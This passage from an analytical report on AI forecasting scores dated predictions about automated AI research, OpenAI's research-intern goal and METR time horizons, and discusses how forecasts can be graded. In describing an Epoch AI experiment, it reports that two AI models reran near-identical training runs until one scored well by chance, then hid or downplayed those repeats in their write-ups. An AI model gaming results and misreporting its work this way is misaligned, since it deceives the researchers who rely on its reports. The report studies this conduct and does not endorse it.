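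Some forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

*AI 2027* forecast that the leading company's revenue would reach $55 billion a year in 2026, which Anthropic passed by July. Its forecast for "time horizon" may never be scored. METR uses this term for the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. *AI 2027* implies a horizon of about three working weeks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, was already near the limit of what METR could measure. METR's headline figures also use 50% reliability, which is easier to reach than 80%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model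 capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He attached no condition, though he announced the goals alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. He also wrote that the company might completely fail, so these are closer to targets than to forecasts.

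On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the first goal had been met, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the published evidence concerns how much OpenAI's staff use AI. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. This shows that staff find agents useful, but people can also use a tool heavily because they have to run it several times to get one good answer. Success rates are more relevant evidence, and they rose for tasks of several lengths, although people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

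OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition, since an intern works under direction and may need correcting. A claim that the system can do research without help would be harder to defend. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents working on open-ended research questions managed the engineering but struggled with other essential parts of research. These results do not contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition excludes open-ended work, but they are relevant to the goal for March 2028.

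A similar problem affects a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was wrong for the software industry as a whole, since Google still put AI's share of its own code at about half in early 2026. Whether it was right about Anthropic depends on which code counts. According to a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, 90% would also mean less than it seems to. The post's guess is that engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value.

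### Two measures of automated research

Two results from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict on how close AI is to doing AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) concluded that AI was "far from" automating AI R&D.

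Owen and Bye, of Epoch AI, tested whether AI models could invent a new method of improving a language model after its initial training. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and compared the results with a human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper describing that method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

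Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups. Two newer models still failed to match the human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

Anthropic's figure is a share of many kinds of work. It builds on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the research at an AI company into more than 60 tasks under six headings: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A model can lead much of the building and running while people do nearly all the deciding. Epoch AI's test, by contrast, requires one model to do most of the steps by itself, well enough to match a good paper.

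The two measures can differ widely. Suppose AI succeeds at each of a project's six stages three times in four. Its average over stages is 75%, but its chance of completing all six without help is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. If a person corrected mistakes after each stage, nearly every project could succeed.

The share does not translate directly into speed either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For research to speed up as much as METR found, AI would also have to help people with the remaining 74%, which it probably does.

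The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's figures suggest it is on track. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated them and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly almost all of it by the end of that year. Epoch AI's result suggests that the last steps are still missing. But Epoch AI tested models that were no longer the newest and compared them with a single invention, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Anthropic's share is the better guide to how much human labour AI saves now, but a test of whole projects is more relevant to a forecast about a researcher that works alone.

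### A deadline for safety research

Safety research has had dated goals too. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it act as people intend. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to work on alignment. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, an unusually precise condition.

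OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned, and former staff told reporters that the team had never received the promised share of computing power. The forecast's deadline is July 2027, and OpenAI said in a September 2026 post that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. Under de Finetti's rule, the forecast would be called off because its condition failed. But OpenAI controlled its own computers, so if July 2027 passes without a solution, it seems right to count the forecast as a miss, as with Ford's self-driving cars.

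Anthropic published a safety roadmap in February 2026 and described its contents as public goals rather than firm commitments. These goals are targets in this report's terms.

### Dates still to come

| Claim | Condition | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: core alignment problems solved | 20% of the computing power secured by mid-2023 | July 2027 | Team dissolved; no solution |
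| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI can do an AI researcher's work | Trends in computing and methods continue | 2027 | Investment above forecast; ability disputed |
| OpenAI, 2025: an automated AI researcher | None stated | March 2028 | First goal met by its own measurements |
| Kokotajlo, revised 2026: programming fully automated | None stated | 2029 (median) | Research at Anthropic speeding up |
| Epoch AI, 2024: a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is possible | Developers pay for it | 2030 | Probably near the trend |
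| The 2019 roadmap: its 20-year goals | Large national centres and shared resources | About 2039 | Small centres; companies paid for the progress |
| Survey, 2023: machines better at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 (50% chance) | Condition has held |

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Several of the verdicts above come from the people who made the forecasts. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI's data are internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. Anthropic's 26% has a similar weakness, because the company's own models supplied the ratings. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

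Anyone can regrade *AI 2027*, because its predictions and results are in a public spreadsheet, but the overall score depends on how the results are combined. The 65% figure is an average over categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project rejected these two figures because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have counted for too much. That reason is sensible, but the group gave it after seeing the results.

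One prediction can be scored in two ways. Progress in METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the group's published curve, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 could see only the curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast as published.

These choices do not look like attempts to flatter the scenario. The AI Futures Project later wrote that the grade was arguably too harsh on research speed. It had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the same later level of help counted as less progress towards the prediction. But by the time it graded the scenario, the project had come to expect later dates. A low grade supported that new view, so the project may have had an interest in grading harshly.

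The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record and published rules. It graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Nearly all of these forecasts looked only a year ahead, so the rate doesn't show how reliable forecasts for the 2030s are.

Outside graders can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed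 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

OpenAI could avoid much of this problem with its March 2028 goal by publishing a test in advance and letting somebody else run it. The test would have to specify how long the research projects are, how much human help the system may have, and who judges the results.

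## How far the past record applies to AI roadmaps

The most important AI forecasts are not due until 2027 or later, so for now readers can judge them only by comparing them with older forecasts. That judgment depends heavily on which older forecasts they choose, because chip makers predicted feature sizes well for two decades, while companies missed most of their dates for self-driving cars.

The older record is a fairly good guide to how quickly organisations will take up AI, and a partial guide to how fast its measured abilities will improve. It is little help in predicting when AI will do AI research by itself, because none of the five earlier technologies could do its own research.

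### Slow use, whatever the capabilities

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Somebody has to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades because each step has its own speed limit.

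A laboratory breakthrough does not count against the view in the paper "AI as Normal Technology." According to the newsletter of the same name, a disappointing model should not persuade people of that view either.

Figures on business use are their best evidence. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Narayanan also points to programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers.

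A 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author of *AI 2027*, also predicted the technology better than its social effects. The essay described what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about where AI is heading, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly got the direction wrong. The genome project had a similar record, with accurate dates for sequencing and poor ones for medicine.

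Critics reply that earlier technologies took over only part of human work, which left people other things to do. The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. Such an AI could presumably also do much of the work needed to introduce it into a business. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, and their forecast of slow change is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

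### Following the trend

Other forecasters extend measured trends in computing power and performance. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons, which tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed this length doubling every four months. In the statistical studies, forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, which supports this approach.

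AI trend forecasts have sometimes been too cautious, as the early chip roadmaps were. In January 2026 the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, noted that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

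A more serious objection is that the trend may not measure useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it would close this 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or 20 months, so the trend forecasters would be less than two years too early. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. His comparison is imperfect because staff choose which tasks to give to AI, and four months is a short period.

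Similarly, chip feature size and clock frequency improved together for decades, and then only feature size continued on trend. A reader in 2001 could have extrapolated both with equal confidence.

### AI that speeds up AI

Some forecasters think all such records will mislead once AI does much of its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, one of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

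The forecast changed because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Models improve because of larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must contribute three units.

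Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × computing power).

With the same computing power, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. The easiest discoveries also come first, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiplier at about 12. Cotra warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

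The same formula also gives a reason to doubt that the acceleration would continue. To double the pace again, from four units to eight, methods would have to contribute seven units, which takes 49 times the original labour. AI would have to multiply human effort about five times more than it does now, and by more still if discoveries get harder. It might do so, since AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce, but the acceleration does not sustain itself automatically.

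Narayanan's objection concerns the work between tasks. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify, leaving them the essential work that is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas. Because parts of METR's report were redacted, the outsiders who changed their forecasts did so largely on trust.

### Little disagreement until recently

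At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, reports that they all thought AI as capable as the best people at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for such AI ranging from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

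The forecasts were so similar for the first few years that early results could not show which side was right. The November forecast is more useful because the end of 2027 is close. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by then, and nobody has slowed development, that will be evidence that the people who expected one were wrong.

### Comparing AI with the five cases

| Feature | Closest past case | Where the match breaks |
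|---|---|---|
| Funding arrived | Semiconductors, whose sales paid for the next generation | AI spending is growing much faster and relies more on expected future sales |
| The goal is measurable | The genome, for benchmark scores; self-driving cars, for "an AI researcher" | Unlike a genome, research has no known total to complete |
| A working method needs only scaling | The genome | Nobody knows how much scaling is enough |
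| Use requires permission or proof of safety | Self-driving cars, for medicine and other risky uses | AI research inside a company needs neither |
| The technology can do its own research | None | The older record has no comparable example |

AI development has plenty of money, so fusion, which was short of it, is a poor comparison, at least for now. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But self-driving cars also had ample funding, and most of their projected dates still slipped.

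Some AI forecasts have more measurable goals than others. Anyone can check a prediction about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but it is much harder to check whether a model has good judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two models at the top of the Capabilities Index.

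The genome planners had a method that worked and knew they needed to sequence 3 billion bases. AI developers also have a method that improves with more computing power, but they do not know whether it will lead to good research judgement, or at what scale. One reason for doubt is that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a computer cannot check which direction is best for a research programme.

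The record of self-driving cars applies best where mistakes are dangerous. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice law and medical regulation give doctors reasons to be careful. Rare errors may also persist, and none of the contributors to the Asterisk essay would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight in 2029. An AI company, however, can let a model run experiments overnight without asking a regulator. If one experiment in ten fails, the company loses only some computing time.

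The nearest precedent for a technology that does its own research is probably the computer, which engineers have long used to design the next generation of chips. Chip progress still stayed fairly steady, perhaps because the computers' help only offset the growing difficulty of the work. This is only weak evidence against a sudden acceleration, because people were still doing the research.

### What AI roadmaps take for granted

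The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They are right to state this assumption, but people could disagree about what counts as substantial. It is also far from certain that the assumption will hold. Calls for a pause have become common since an open letter in 2023, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of public alarm a year. None of these calls or waves of alarm has stopped development so far. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

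Power and chips are easier to monitor, because Epoch AI and others publish estimates. The main weakness is that they are concentrated in the United States, which has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. A shortage of electricity there, or a change in American law, could delay most of the industry at once.

Safety methods differ from other conditions because companies can train more capable models without them. The Asterisk essay describes alignment as unsolved, but the lack of safety methods will delay a roadmap only if somebody decides to wait for them. A roadmap should specify whether its outcome is a system that can do research or one that people can safely trust to do it, since the second could take much longer.

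Anthropic's safety policy includes an unusually precise condition of this kind. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

### Forecasters who can change the result

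If Anthropic slowed down, that decision might make its own forecasts fail. It seems fair to void those forecasts if the company had announced in advance what finding would make it stop. Without such an announcement, it could describe any delay as caution, so a scorer should count the failed forecasts as misses.

AI companies also have mixed incentives when they report how fast they are moving. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the claims of acceleration appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The sale would be a reason to exaggerate. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a more modest claim in public than in private. Its public report in August stated that AI was not yet doubling its research speed, while the private version stated that a doubling was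 already plausible.

Some forecasters publish dates because they hope to be wrong. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if governments do nothing and 5% if they require certain tests. Before she publishes, she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a law, so the overall chance of an accident is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 36.5%. If she expects her warning to raise the chance of a law to 30%, the overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 29.5%. Her unconditional forecast should be the lower figure, because it includes the effect she expects her warning to have.

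Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of an accident by 2030 unless governments pass a law. If the law passes and there is no accident, nobody can tell whether the 40% was right. Her critics will call it a false alarm, and she will say that the warning worked. She can make her case more credible by naming beforehand the action that would prevent the accident. If governments then do nothing and there is no accident by 2030, she cannot claim that her warning prevented one. That outcome would not prove her forecast wrong, though, because she gave it a 60% chance.

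Warnings can also help bring about what they describe, much as the chip roadmap may have done, if governments and investors respond by racing to build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and it could come true partly because governments follow their advice to keep people in control of AI.

### Rewriting a vague claim

In May 2026 Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* reported that AI labs were "close to automating their R&D cycle". This is so vague that a reader could argue it is already true or still be waiting for it in 2035. The table restates it as a forecast that someone could score. The probabilities are only examples.

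| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | From January 2027 to June 2028, no law, court order or company decision stops two or more of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from training new general-purpose models for 90 days in a row |
| Chance that the condition holds | 85% |
| Outcome | By June 30, 2028, one AI system completes at least 5 of 10 unpublished AI research projects without human help, each of which took a skilled researcher about a month |
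| Chance of the outcome if the condition holds | 40% |
| Chance of the outcome if it fails | 15% |
| Judge | Five researchers with no financial stake in an AI company, who compare the results with the human ones without knowing which is which |
| Early milestone | By June 30, 2027, an AI system achieves at least half the gain of a human-designed training method it has not seen (50% chance) |

The forecaster gives the condition an 85% chance of holding, and the outcome a 40% chance if it holds and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of the outcome is therefore 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 36%. If two companies stop training for six months, the condition fails and the 40% forecast is called off, but the 85% forecast still gets a poor Brier score of 0.72. The milestone extends Epoch AI's experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain. The milestone result would provide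 some evidence about the forecaster's technical judgement even if the main forecast were later called off because of a slowdown.

People who disagree can put their own numbers in the same table. Someone who expects automated research soon might replace the 40% with 80%, and a sceptic might choose 10%. If the condition holds and a system passes, the first person scores 0.04 and the sceptic scores 0.81. If the condition holds but no system passes, their scores are 0.64 and 0.01 respectively.

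Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either result, because their main claim is about use. To test that claim, forecasters could estimate the chance that, for example, half of American businesses use AI by the end of 2029, first assuming that a system passes the research test and then assuming that none does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the two estimates should be nearly the same.
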